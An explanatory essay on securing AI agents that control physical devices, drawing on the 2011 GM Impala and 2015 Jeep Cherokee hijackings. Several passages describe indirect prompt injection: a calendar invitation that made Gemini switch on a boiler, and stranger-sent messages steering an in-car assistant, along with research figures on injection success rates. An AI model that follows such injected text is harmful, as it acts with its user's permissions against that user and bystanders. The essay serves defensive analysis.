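# Securing AI agents that act in the physical world against remote hijacking: what car security teaches

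## How cars and AI agents can be taken over from a distance

Remote hijacking means taking control of a machine's physical functions without touching the machine or having its owner's permission. The attacker controls its actuators, the parts that turn a signal into a physical effect, such as brakes, motors, door locks and boiler switches. Stealing data from a machine or knocking it offline is a different kind of attack, though the same flaw often allows all three.

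Cars were the first mass-market machines that researchers showed could be taken over through a network, in 2011, and carmakers and regulators have had some fifteen years to respond. The problem is newer for AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other software or through actuators. An agent in a robot runs on networked computers, so attacks that worked against cars may work against it too. An outsider can also write text that the model reads and follows as instructions, which was not possible with the cars of 2011.

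### Inside a connected car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called control units, that constantly exchange messages. Each runs a function such as the engine, the brakes, the airbags or the locks. Foster and Koscher (2015) explain in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* that the transmission's unit can request less torque from the engine's unit to make gear changes smoother. In one car they examined, the radio adjusted its volume using the speed sent out by the brake unit. The radio also produced the clicking of the turn signal, which no longer came from a relay.

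A separate wire for every pair of units would be heavy and expensive, so the units share wiring called the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), which the German supplier Bosch began to develop in 1983. Every unit on the bus receives every message. A number at the front normally gives the type of message and its priority, and each unit acts on the types it needs. The message also carries a checksum, a number computed from its contents, so that receivers can discard messages garbled by electrical noise. But any unit can send any message, and Foster and Koscher point out that the others cannot verify where it came from.

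Many cars have several of these buses, connected by a gateway that passes selected messages from one bus to another and blocks the rest. The layout of buses and gateways varies widely between makers. The telematics unit connects the car to the mobile network and, through it, to the maker's servers, called the back end, which hold customer accounts and send commands to cars.

Suppose an owner on a winter morning opens the maker's phone app and presses the button that warms the car. In a typical design:

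1. The app sends the request to the back end, which checks that the owner has logged in and that the account includes this car.
2. The back end sends a command over the mobile network to the telematics unit.
3. The telematics unit puts a message on its bus, and the gateway passes it to the bus where the climate unit sits.
4. The climate unit receives a message of the right type and switches on the heater.

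Identity checks happen early in this chain. The back end verifies the owner's identity, and the telematics unit should verify that the command came from the back end. On a plain CAN bus, the climate unit then heats the cabin without checking which device sent the command.

### Inside an AI agent

The core of an agent is a model, usually a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Its context is everything it is given to read at one time: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents or messages the software has fetched. The model can use other pieces of software, called tools, by making tool calls, which are structured requests to do something. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards institute, describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts the model, acts on the output (for example, by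 calling a function), and puts the result into the next prompt.

In a machine with actuators, the model is the planner, which decides what to do next. A controller, which is mostly ordinary software, works out how the parts should move. Some robots combine the two in a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and outputs movements.

In Google's advertising for its Gemini model in cars, a driver says "It's foggy and freezing in here", and the assistant replies that it is turning up the heat and switching on the window defroster. In the usual design, speech recognition turns the remark into text, which goes into the model's context with the developer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs two tool calls, one for the temperature and one for the defroster. The car's software converts them into messages for the climate unit, and the heater then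 comes on much as it did for the phone app. A report of the result goes back into the context, and the model composes the spoken reply.

The driver mentioned neither a heater nor a defroster. The product is attractive because it can infer what the driver wants, but this also makes it hard to secure. A button in an app stands for one command, whereas nobody can list in advance all the sentences that should turn on a heater, or all those that should not.

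Below the planner, cars and robots have a lot in common. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe both with the same four layers: sensors and actuators at the bottom, then the operating system and internal communications, then the software that perceives and decides, then cloud services. Some robots also use CAN. They argue that a body adds the risk that physical motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

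Agents of this kind are already common on the road. General Motors announced in 2026 that it would bring Gemini to about 4 million vehicles in the United States, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US*. *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, on the company's technician site GM TechLink, lists reading and answering text messages and adjusting the climate control among the things owners can ask for. The same assistant thus processes text from strangers and controls actuators. BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also have language-model assistants, and *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (2026) describes such systems as already able to control the climate, windows and lighting. Car assistants are also being linked more closely to personal data. In *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, Bonifacic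 (2026) reported in October that Personal Intelligence would reach cars with Google's built-in software in the coming months.

Even a hijacked assistant that can control only the climate, windows and lights, not the steering or brakes, could cause a crash by distracting the driver. The *Agent2Agent* paper cites research in which attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction ended.

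Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. By early July 2026, robots from the Californian company Figure had begun sorting parts under real assembly conditions at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to a Russian technology site (Darth Sahara, 2026, *BMW запустила гуманоидных роботов Figure 03 в производстве*). Figure has also tested its robots in 30 homes they had not encountered before, on chores such as folding towels and making beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Few people would buy a robot that fails this often, but a machine strong enough to make a bed is worth securing before it becomes reliable.

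### Three ways in

An attacker can try to run code on the machine by exploiting a software flaw in a part that accepts outside input, such as the telematics unit or a Bluetooth radio. In a car, that code can then send messages on the CAN bus, and the control units act on them. Two researchers took over a Jeep on the road this way in 2015. In a robot, the code can send movement commands to the controller. Feng and colleagues note that an attack at this level bypasses the decision-making software, so even careful training of the planner to refuse harmful requests does not stop it.

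An attacker can also leave the machine's software alone and take over something authorized to command it, such as a customer's account, an employee's login or a back-end server. The car then receives a valid order through the usual channel and unlocks its doors. Since the car is working as designed, patching it may not help. Taking over the back end may expose every car the maker has connected, rather than the one customer's car exposed by a stolen password.

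Indirect prompt injection is an attack specific to AI agents that requires neither a conventional software flaw nor a stolen password. The attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, on a web page or on a sign in front of a robot's camera, and the model follows it as if the user had given the order. The agent then acts with its own tools and its user's permissions. In 2025, researchers used a calendar invitation to make Gemini switch on a boiler.

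Real attacks can combine these. Someone who breaks into an update server gains a position of authority and can use it to install code on a whole fleet. Deceiving a sensor is a related problem. For example, a well-timed laser pulse can make a self-driving car brake for an obstacle that does not exist. Here the attacker falsifies what the machine senses instead of giving it an order, and the machine responds correctly to the false input.

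### Why a language model can take a stranger's text for an order

Most software keeps instructions and data apart, and engineers have often found a fix where it failed to. In SQL injection, for example, a visitor types something into a website's form and the site's database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database treats whatever arrives from the form purely as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security professionals against expecting a similar fix for language models. A model only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from the tokens before it, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

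The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all enter the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers label each part by its source and train the model to give the user's words more authority than the contents of a web page. These labels help, but they are not a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts it, because training alone makes the model follow them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the paper's measure of this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

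*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injected instructions, distinguishes between the presence of such an instruction in the context and a hijack, since the model may ignore the text. Models often do ignore it. In one test by Ye and colleagues on OpenAI models from 2025, plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The same paper cites work in which human testers who could adapt their attacks routinely reached success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The second result matters more for a boiler or a door lock, because attackers can keep trying after a first attempt fails.

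Experts disagree about whether the gap can be closed. David C thinks it quite possible that it never will be, and recommends that designers treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a system with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating instructions from data a key research problem, "if attainable". The *Lifecycle* survey is more hopeful and lists candidate designs, including blocks of context that the model could read for information but that could not change its goals or permissions. For machines on sale in 2026, it is safer to assume that the gap can't be closed and that an injection can, at worst, do roughly what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

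The CAN bus is similar in that a false message has the same standing as a true one. Cryptographic signatures, a remedy for cars, work less well for AI agents. If control units signed their messages, a receiver could reject one from an impostor, and the remaining messages would be commands of known types with known effects. A signature on an email proves who sent it but doesn't make the model less likely to follow the instructions in it. The *Agent2Agent* paper finds this weakness in a protocol that agents from different companies use to communicate. The protocol authenticates the sender, but an authenticated agent that someone has compromised can still pass on text, which enters the receiving model's context with the same privilege as a human's words.

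### Injection and jailbreak

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, has complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to do something its safety training forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and NIST observes that the user is often the victim. The injected order may also be something the model is allowed to do, such as switching on a boiler for a home assistant's owner. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection when an ordinary-looking request comes from the wrong person.

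The terms overlap in the literature, since an attacker can also hide a jailbreak inside a document. They are also harder to tell apart for a robot in a public place that takes spoken requests from anyone nearby, because it may be unclear who its user is.

### Faults and adversaries

Engineers had methods for making dangerous machines safer long before they worried about hackers. These methods, known as functional safety, prevent harm from faults and accidents, such as a broken sensor or a programmer's mistake, whereas security deals with people who intend harm. Functional safety has mature standards, with IEC 61508 applying generally and ISO 10218 covering industrial robots.

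The checksum on a CAN message is a functional safety measure. It detects errors caused by noise very well, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can compute a correct checksum for a false message as easily as any control unit can. Backup sensors have a similar limit. If two sensors fail independently, an engineer can multiply their small failure probabilities to get the tiny probability that both fail at once. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker can reach both sensors and make them fail together.

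Some safety measures work regardless of what makes a robot behave dangerously. The specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the force and pressure a human body can tolerate from a robot working beside it. A motor too weak to exceed those limits will stay within them no matter who controls the robot. But if the limit exists only in software, an attacker who can rewrite the software can remove it.

Feng and colleagues add a third, much less settled field they call behavioural safety, which covers harm caused by the agent's own decisions when no component has failed. Prompt injection is partly a behavioural safety problem as well as a security one. After such an attack, an investigator might find the motors, wiring and controller all working properly. The evidence would be in what the model had read. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, including, if necessary, the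 model's full input and output and its tool calls.

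## The 2011 takeover of a General Motors car

General Motors (GM) sells a service called OnStar, which links a car to the company's call centre over the mobile network, to summon help after a crash, for example. When GM began advertising it, Stefan Savage of UC San Diego and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington suspected that it had security holes. Their teams bought two 2009 Chevrolet Impalas, one for each university, and published the results in two papers.

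For the 2010 paper *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, Koscher and colleagues plugged into the car's internal network to see how much harm an attacker who already had that access could do. They didn't know how GM meant the parts to work, so they sent messages and watched what happened. They sent random messages to the brake controller, a method called fuzzing. Koscher recalls in UC San Diego's *Computer scientists honored for their work discovering that cars are vulnerable* (2021) that this put the controller into a test mode. The team could then release the brake pressure, so the brakes did not work, or hold it at full, so the car braked hard. They could also control the engine, lights and locks.

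Critics objected that anyone who can get at a car's wiring can also cut its brake lines. When UC San Diego (2010) announced the paper, the researchers told owners not to be overly concerned, because the attack took great skill and they knew of nobody targeting cars. But they also called the work a wake-up call for the industry.

### Sorting the ways in

The second paper dealt with the objection about physical access, which Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), called justifiable. They assumed an attacker who could buy a car of the same model, take its software apart and prepare an attack at leisure. They then sorted the car's attack surface by how close this person must come to the victim's car:

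- **Indirect physical access.** The attacker never touches the car, but something that does touch it carries the attack, such as a music disc, a phone on a cable or a mechanic's diagnostic tool.
- **Short-range wireless.** The attacker has a transmitter within roughly 5 to 300 metres, in reach of the car's Bluetooth, keyless entry or tire-pressure sensors.
- **Long-range wireless.** The attacker can be more than a kilometre away and uses broadcast signals, such as satellite radio, or the telematics unit's mobile connection.

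Grouping attacks by distance is a better guide to risk than a list of components, because distance largely determines how hard an attack is to carry out and how many cars it can reach. An attacker has to get a doctored disc into the right car and can't choose when the driver plays it. Over a mobile connection, the attacker can send and receive data from anywhere, largely anonymously.

The researchers tested at least one channel in each category and found a usable flaw every time. The ratings below are their own.

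| Channel | Would the driver or mechanic notice? | Scale | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc carrying a false software update | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Disc carrying a doctored song | Yes, as a faulty disc | Medium | Medium to high |
| Diagnostic tool, used to reach one car | No | Small | Low |
| Diagnostic tool, itself infected | No | Spreads by itself | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the owner's infected phone | No | Large | Low to medium |
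| Bluetooth, from the attacker's own device | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Phone call to the car | No | Large | Medium to high |

On these ratings, the diagnostic tool looks worse than the phone call that became famous. Dealerships used the same device on all of the maker's current models, and most owners would never see it. An infected tool could plant code in every car a mechanic connected it to, and the researchers showed that the infection could also spread to other such tools in range.

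The phone attack began with a call to the car's telematics unit, and no step of it alerted the driver. After enough attempts, a faulty login check let the researchers in. This kept the line open long enough for them to exploit a second flaw and run code on the unit, which then downloaded the rest of their software over its own data connection.

Every channel in the table, even the disc player, gave an attacker full control of the car's electronics. The Impala had several CAN buses, but a few control units were connected to more than one, and an attacker on one bus could reprogram them to pass messages to another. So an attacker who broke into the radio could also control the brakes. The attacker could not steer the car, because its computers did not control the steering. Industry experts told the team that carmakers had often separated the buses to manage traffic and ease integration, and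 not necessarily for security.

The team also tested what an attacker could do afterwards. They made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime in response to a single command. They tracked a car's location, recorded conversations in the cabin, and unlocked and started a car so that an accomplice could drive it without a key. Checkoway and colleagues regarded theft and eavesdropping as more likely motives than mass sabotage, which they called highly speculative.

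### Flaws where one supplier's code meets another's

Checkoway and colleagues noticed that almost all the flaws they had found lay at the boundaries between pieces of software written by different organisations.

The modem's software for turning sounds on a phone call into data came from a supplier, Airbiquity, and could deliver messages of up to 1,024 bytes. Someone else wrote the code that passed those messages to the rest of the telematics unit, and assumed that none would be much longer than 100 bytes, presumably because genuine commands never were. A longer message overflowed the memory set aside for it, which let an attacker run their own code.

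The modem software would pass a test on its own, because it correctly delivers messages of every length it is supposed to handle. The receiving code would also pass if testers sent it only genuine commands. The failure appears only when someone connects the two and sends a message that no honest sender would send, and neither supplier had a reason to run that test.

The other flaws were similar. The Bluetooth flaw was in custom code wrapped around a widely used library. The diagnostic tool's flaw was in scripts that connected the supplier's own protocol to standard Linux software. The disc player had a leftover update function that the carmaker apparently did not know about.

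Such mistakes occur in all kinds of software, but the way carmakers buy parts makes them more likely. A carmaker writes a specification, and a supplier delivers a finished unit, often keeping the source code as a trade secret. The researchers found units from different model years that did the same job with completely different code, because the carmaker had changed suppliers. Reviewing the boundary between two units requires seeing the code on both sides, but Savage says in The Register's *Stop the music! Booby-trapped song carjacked vehicles* (2016) that "no party in the world has access to all of a car's source code".

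In response to the brake result, GM's staff told the team that there was no way to make the brake controller turn off the brakes. Savage explained to UC San Diego that the company knew how the system was supposed to work, whereas the researchers knew only what the car actually did.

This evidence comes from one model of car and a few flaws, and "virtually all" may be slightly overstated. The login check failed because of two programming errors. From the paper's description, these seem to have been ordinary mistakes inside the telematics unit's own software, so better testing at the boundaries would probably have missed them.

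The recommended repairs were cheap. The car should refuse to pair with a Bluetooth device unless the driver has asked it to. An incoming call should do no more than wake the telematics unit, which would then contact the maker itself. Software should check the length of the data it receives, and makers should remove unneeded programs that help an intruder. Checkoway and colleagues said that none of these measures was new. Carmakers had not adopted them because nobody had yet been attacking cars.

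### Nearly five years to a repair

The researchers told GM and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in the spring of 2010. They gave their attack code only to GM and did not name the car in their papers. According to Allen School News' *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021), GM's representatives at first did not believe some of the results, and the team walked them through the work. NHTSA had nobody on staff with computer security expertise.

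The 2011 paper said that many of the flaws "have or will soon be addressed", which proved far too optimistic for the phone-call attack, as WIRED reported in September 2015. GM corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but this did not protect cars already sold with the eighth-generation unit. Checkoway estimated that several million vulnerable vehicles remained on the road.

GM first tried to protect those cars by blocking connections in the network. In 2011 it had the mobile operator Verizon stop OnStar units from connecting to any server except GM's own, which would prevent a hijacked unit from downloading the attacker's software but left the flaws in the car unfixed. The researchers soon found that about once in every 10 or 12 restarts, their Impala joined the network in a way that escaped the block. The block was therefore poor protection against an attacker who could dial thousands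 of cars and wait to reach ones that had escaped it. The researchers warned GM, which adjusted the block, but they took over the car again for a television documentary in 2012 and for the programme *60 Minutes* in late 2014.

GM began the full repair in November 2014 and finished it in early 2015, sending corrected software to millions of cars over the mobile network. The researchers were surprised, because they had thought the old units could be updated only at a dealership. Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, told WIRED that the company had found a way to update a system "not necessarily designed to do so". He also admitted that GM had not been organised to deal with the problem in 2010. By July 2015, GM could fix a flaw in its OnStar phone app in two days.

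So the delay had a technical cause and an organisational one. GM had sold millions of connected computers without a ready way to fix them, and it had no team responsible for finding one. The lack of a team may have mattered more, since the old units turned out to be updatable.

### What the silence protected and what it delayed

Savage defends withholding the name by arguing that publicity in 2010 would have aided attackers before GM could protect anyone. Even a partial account might have helped them recreate the attack, and the cars would have stayed vulnerable until GM learned how to repair them. He has seen no evidence that anyone else found the attack in those five years, though he admits that a state could have used it unnoticed.

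The researchers also changed GM by working with it privately. By 2016, the company had 100 engineers working on the security of its cars, Savage told The Register. NHTSA set up a cybersecurity unit with its own laboratory. Allen School News also credits the research with prompting security standards and an organization through which carmakers share information about threats.

But these gains did little for drivers of the affected Impalas, who didn't know that their car was the one in the research papers and so could not demand a repair or decide to do without OnStar. GM faced no pressure from customers or the press, and NHTSA, which knew the car's identity, was not able to judge the problem. Charlie Miller, who took over a Jeep with a fellow researcher in 2015, told WIRED that they chose a public demonstration partly because the academics' quieter approach had not had the impact they wanted.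 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of publicity. Chrysler had issued a software fix before the Jeep research came out, so it too had private warning. By 2015 the industry had also spent five years learning about car security, in part from the Impala work. Naming GM in the spring of 2010 might well have caused panic without leading to a patch.

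The researchers' silence after the network block failed is much harder to defend. By 2012 they knew that GM's fix did not hold, and GM knew that nobody would hear about it. The team could have privately warned GM that it would name the car after a set date. That would have kept most of the protection that silence offered while putting more pressure on GM to fix the flaw. Savage has since moved toward open disclosure. In August 2015 he and his colleagues published an attack on a gadget that drivers plug into their dashboards for insurance, and they named every company involved. He told WIRED that protecting cars had become a question of "resources and will. But not ignorance."

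### The same boundaries in an AI agent

AI agents, too, are assembled from parts that come from different sources. In the GM cars that now carry Gemini, the model comes from Google, the car from GM, and the text messages from anyone who has the driver's number. A home or office agent may combine one company's model, another company's software for running it, and a dozen plug-ins from strangers.

Suppose each supplier tests its own part of an AI agent, and every part passes. The messaging tool returns messages accurately, the heating tool sets the temperature it receives, and the model follows instructions well. A stranger's message can still turn up the heating, because the heating tool's developer assumed that any request would come from the user, and the messaging tool's developer assumed that a person would read the output. The modem problem also came from a mistaken assumption, though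 that one was about length rather than authority.

Prompt injection also has no fix as simple as the length check that would correct the modem code. A carmaker with a supplier's source code could read it for errors, but a company with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot read them in the same way to learn how the model will respond to a hostile message.

That leaves testing the finished agent as the Impala researchers tested the finished car, with little regard for what its makers intended. Testers would feed hostile text through every tool that brings in outside material and watch what the actuators do. They would have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed a plug-in or the model, because a new model may do the same job in an entirely different way, as control units from different model years may.

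## The 2015 Jeep takeover and the recall of 1.4 million vehicles

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security consultancy IOActive, used grants from the US military research agency DARPA to take control of a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius. They needed physical access to both cars, which drew the same objection that the first Impala paper had met. Toyota replied that the industry was focused on preventing wireless attacks and that its own systems were "robust and secure". *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they then took over, from another city, a car they had not modified.

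They chose the car by comparing the electronics of many models in 2014. They wanted a car with many remote entry points, few obstacles between those and the critical control units, and computers that could physically move the car. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three models that stood out, and they could afford it. Unlike the Impala, it could keep itself in its lane and park itself, so its steering unit had to obey messages on the CAN bus.

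### From the mobile network to the brakes

The Jeep's touchscreen radio, the Harman-supplied Uconnect, handled music, navigation, apps, a Wi-Fi hotspot and the car's mobile connection. Its main chip ran the apps and communicated with the outside world. A smaller chip exchanged messages over the car's two CAN buses. One bus served comfort functions such as the heated seats, and the other served the engine, brakes and steering.

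The attack had three stages:

1. The main chip ran a service that its own programs used to pass requests to one another. This service also accepted connections from outside, without a login, and would run commands for whoever connected.
2. From the main chip, the researchers replaced the smaller chip's software with a version they had altered.
3. The smaller chip then put messages of their choosing on the CAN buses, and the control units acted on many of them.

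The researchers first connected through the Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres and worked only if the owner paid for it. They assumed that the mobile operator, Sprint, would block traffic between customers' devices, so they tested the mobile connection with a miniature cell tower of their own. They later found that Sprint did not block such traffic. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, could connect to the Jeep in St. Louis, and so could any device on Sprint's network anywhere in the country. The driver didn't have to do anything for the attack to work. The researchers warned that an infected car could find and infect other vulnerable cars on its own.

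### What would have stopped them

The first missing barrier was a limit on who could send commands to the radio. FCA US (2015), as Chrysler's American company was then called, told NHTSA that the radio had "unintentionally" been left open to commands from unauthenticated sources and that its firewall let outside devices in by default. Closing the service to outsiders, or requiring a login, would have stopped the attack over both Wi-Fi and the mobile network. If Sprint had blocked traffic between its customers, it would have stopped only the attack over the mobile network.

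The smaller chip also accepted software without the maker's digital signature. If it had required that signature, the researchers could not have altered it in this way. They would have needed another route to the brakes, but they could still have tracked the car, set the fan speed, turned up the music and blanked the screen, because the main chip could do all that by itself. A language-model assistant in a 2026 car has similar powers by design, so an attacker who hijacks it with injected text starts with some of the abilities Miller and Valasek had after the first stage of their attack.

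The third weakness was poor separation, since the radio was connected to both buses with no gateway between it and the brakes. A gateway that let through only a short list of harmless messages would have contained the attack even after the researchers had altered the smaller chip, provided that they could not reprogram the gateway too. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice about the flaw, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), advised makers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications, or carefully limit access to them. According to the notice, software updates are necessary but insufficient, because complex software always contains undiscovered flaws.

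Other carmakers also used Harman radios, which allows a rough comparison with the Jeep. On 29 July 2015, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, EQ15-005, to learn whether Harman's products for other companies had similar flaws, according to the notice that Autoblog (2015) reproduced. Harman's Paliwal told Claims Journal (2015) that the Jeep's weakness was "like having full security in your house and leaving the door open".

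NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2016 without action. *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the agency found Audi and Bentley had several layers of security and had divided their cars' communications into separate domains. Audi also put its wireless services on a separate hardware module and placed a gateway between the domains, according to *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking*, on the site CarComplaints.com. NHTSA based its conclusion on a review of technical information, which is weaker evidence than an attempt to break in. Still, the finding suggests that how a carmaker installs a part can matter as much as who supplied it.

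### What they could do, and at what speed

Miller and Valasek had only partial control of the Jeep. They could operate the turn signals and door locks or show a false engine speed by forging the normal messages that control units exchange during driving. To stop the engine or disable the brakes, they needed diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for testing. Most control units ignore these when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 mph.

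Steering and automatic braking respond to normal messages, so in principle the researchers could have forged these messages at any speed. But the genuine control units kept sending messages that contradicted the forged ones. The Prius had acted on whichever message arrived more often. The Jeep's brake unit detected the conflict and turned off collision prevention, and its parking system also shut down when messages disagreed. To control the steering completely, the researchers first had to silence the genuine parking unit with a diagnostic message, which again restricted them to low speeds. When the story became public in July 2015, they could control the steering only in reverse, according to the WIRED article that the CERT Coordination Center cites.

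The conflict check is useful for AI agents because it doesn't depend on recognising an attacker. The brake unit refused contradictory orders, whoever sent them. But such checks protect only the functions they cover. The researchers could disable the Jeep's transmission at highway speed, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to get it back. In later tests, they turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph, according to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*. They had already warned in their 2015 paper that an attacker might get past the speed check by forging the car's speed.

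In an updated recall filing, FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), Chrysler stressed that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. The researchers needed a Jeep of their own to develop the attack, but they didn't need to touch the victim's.

### Eighteen months of warnings

Chrysler's filings, NHTSA's notices and the researchers' own timeline give this order of events:

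| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside firm hired to test security finds the flaw |
| July 2014 | Chrysler begins closing the open service in new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek tell Chrysler about the exposed service |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send CAN messages, and that they will present their work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the service is reachable over the mobile network |
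| 16 July 2015 | Chrysler releases a software patch |
| 21 July 2015 | WIRED publishes its article, and NHTSA asks Chrysler for a recall |
| 23 July 2015 | Sprint's block takes effect nationwide, and Chrysler files recall 15V-461 |
| 24 July 2015 | NHTSA opens query RQ15-004 into the recall |
| 11 August 2015 | Chrysler reports another 7,810 vehicles, all Jeep Renegades |
| January 2016 | NHTSA closes RQ15-004 and the Harman inquiry |

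Chrysler thus knew about the open service nine months before the researchers' first warning. It started repairing new cars within six months, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited a year and a half for a patch. Chrysler may not have understood at first how serious the flaw was. Judging by the researchers' timeline, they did not tell the company until May 2015 that an attacker could be anywhere in the country. Another two months passed before Sprint blocked access. Sprint finished testing the block in one market on 22 July and applied it nationwide the next day.

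Chrysler released the patch as a routine update. On 15 July it told NHTSA that it planned to offer the new software under an extended warranty. In a statement quoted by Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, the company compared the car to a smartphone or tablet that needs updates "for improved security protection". Owners had to load the software from a memory stick or visit a dealer, and the statement gave them little reason to hurry. Hackett objected that Chrysler had neither recalled the cars nor given them a way to update automatically.

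### What the network block could and could not do

Sprint's block protected even unpatched cars and required nothing from their owners. ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from the US government's team for industrial control systems, confirmed that the attack no longer worked remotely but warned that the radio's software remained vulnerable until patched. Valasek and Miller wrote that someone close to an unpatched car could still get in through its Wi-Fi or a private cell tower. Chrysler said the remaining risk had a range of about 30 metres and applied only to the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the Wi-Fi hotspot. NHTSA later recorded that the short-range flaws had been blocked too, on 27 July.

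General Motors had also tried a block in the network, but its test car sometimes got around it. Sprint's block seems to have worked better, perhaps because it closed a path into the cars that no customer needed. An operator would find prompt injection much harder to block this way, because hostile text arrives by the same path as the material the agent is supposed to read.

### 471,000 cars or 1.4 million

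Before the recall, Miller and Valasek tried to estimate how many cars were exposed. They searched Sprint's network for vehicles that answered, without breaking into them, and found 2,695, of which 21 were duplicates. They then borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If a second catch contains many animals already marked in the first, the population is probably small. If it contains few, the population is large. For two catches of size *n* with *m* animals in common, the simplest estimate is *n*²/*m*. The researchers used a slightly corrected version:

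2,694² ÷ 19 ≈ 382,000, with a standard deviation of about 89,000

That gave an estimate of 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles. Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million, three times the upper figure, and the researchers conceded that their estimate had been "a bit low".

Chance alone can't explain so large a gap. The recall covered every car with the affected radio models, whereas the researchers could find only cars that were connected during their search. Their method also assumes that every car is equally likely to be found. If some cars were online far more than others, the researchers would have found the same ones repeatedly, which would have made their estimate too low. They acknowledged that their search did not exactly fit the model and said that Chrysler knew the real number. For a fleet of robots or home agents, too, the maker's records are likely to give a much better count than an outsider's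 scan.

### The demonstration on the highway

For the WIRED article, the reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep along a highway outside St. Louis while Miller and Valasek attacked it from miles away. They turned up the radio and air conditioning, then disabled the transmission, which briefly stranded Greenberg on the road as a truck swerved past.

Hackett reported that several people called the test irresponsible. The news site Fusion described it as "a really, really dumb stunt", and one angry viewer apparently called the police. A security researcher told Forbes that the profession should not condone such behaviour, but Miller maintained that they had done it "in as safe a way as we could". The security researcher Robert Graham argued that the risk was small and the benefits very large, and Hackett's colleague Daniel Roberts praised it as important journalism. Hackett thought the team could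 have used an empty parking lot or a test track, but he did not want the argument to distract from how poorly carmakers were securing their cars.

The benefits Graham had in mind came mostly from showing the public that a named car could be hijacked, which a film shot on a closed track would also have done. Using a highway made the story more frightening and may have drawn more attention. But the other drivers had not agreed to take part, and the researchers could not control how they reacted when a car ahead lost power.

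It is hard to tell how much the drama contributed to the recall. Chrysler had briefed NHTSA on 15 and 17 July, but the agency asked for a recall only on the 21st, the day the article appeared, which suggests publicity mattered. However, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice opening query RQ15-004, records that the agency received the researchers' technical report on the 20th. Its staff could have reached the same decision from the report alone.

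### A recall without an accident

In the United States, a recall is a legal process for repairing cars that are unsafe or break a federal safety standard. The maker must tell NHTSA and the owners about a safety-related defect and fix it for free. If the maker does not act, NHTSA can determine that a defect exists and order a recall. Cars can be repaired without going back to the factory, and in this case Chrysler mailed owners a USB stick.

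NHTSA (2016) set out its reading of the law in draft guidance the following April. A defect can lie in a car's design, performance, construction, components or materials, and software counts as vehicle equipment. To justify a recall, the defect must also pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In a 1977 case over General Motors carburetors that could cause engine fires, the court found even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries unreasonable. Courts have also treated some defects that cause loss of control as safety-related no matter how few injuries are likely.

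Chrysler denied that the Jeep's flaw met the legal definition of a defect. It told NHTSA that it knew of no real-world case of unlawful remote access to its vehicles, and that Sprint's block had removed all known long-range risk. It agreed to a recall "in the interest of protecting its customers" while stating that it had not determined that a defect existed. Yet it began its letter to owners, FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, by telling them it had decided that a safety defect "exists". That wording is probably a standard legal formula. In practice, Chrysler accepted the duties that come with a defect without conceding the legal point, and no court had to settle it.

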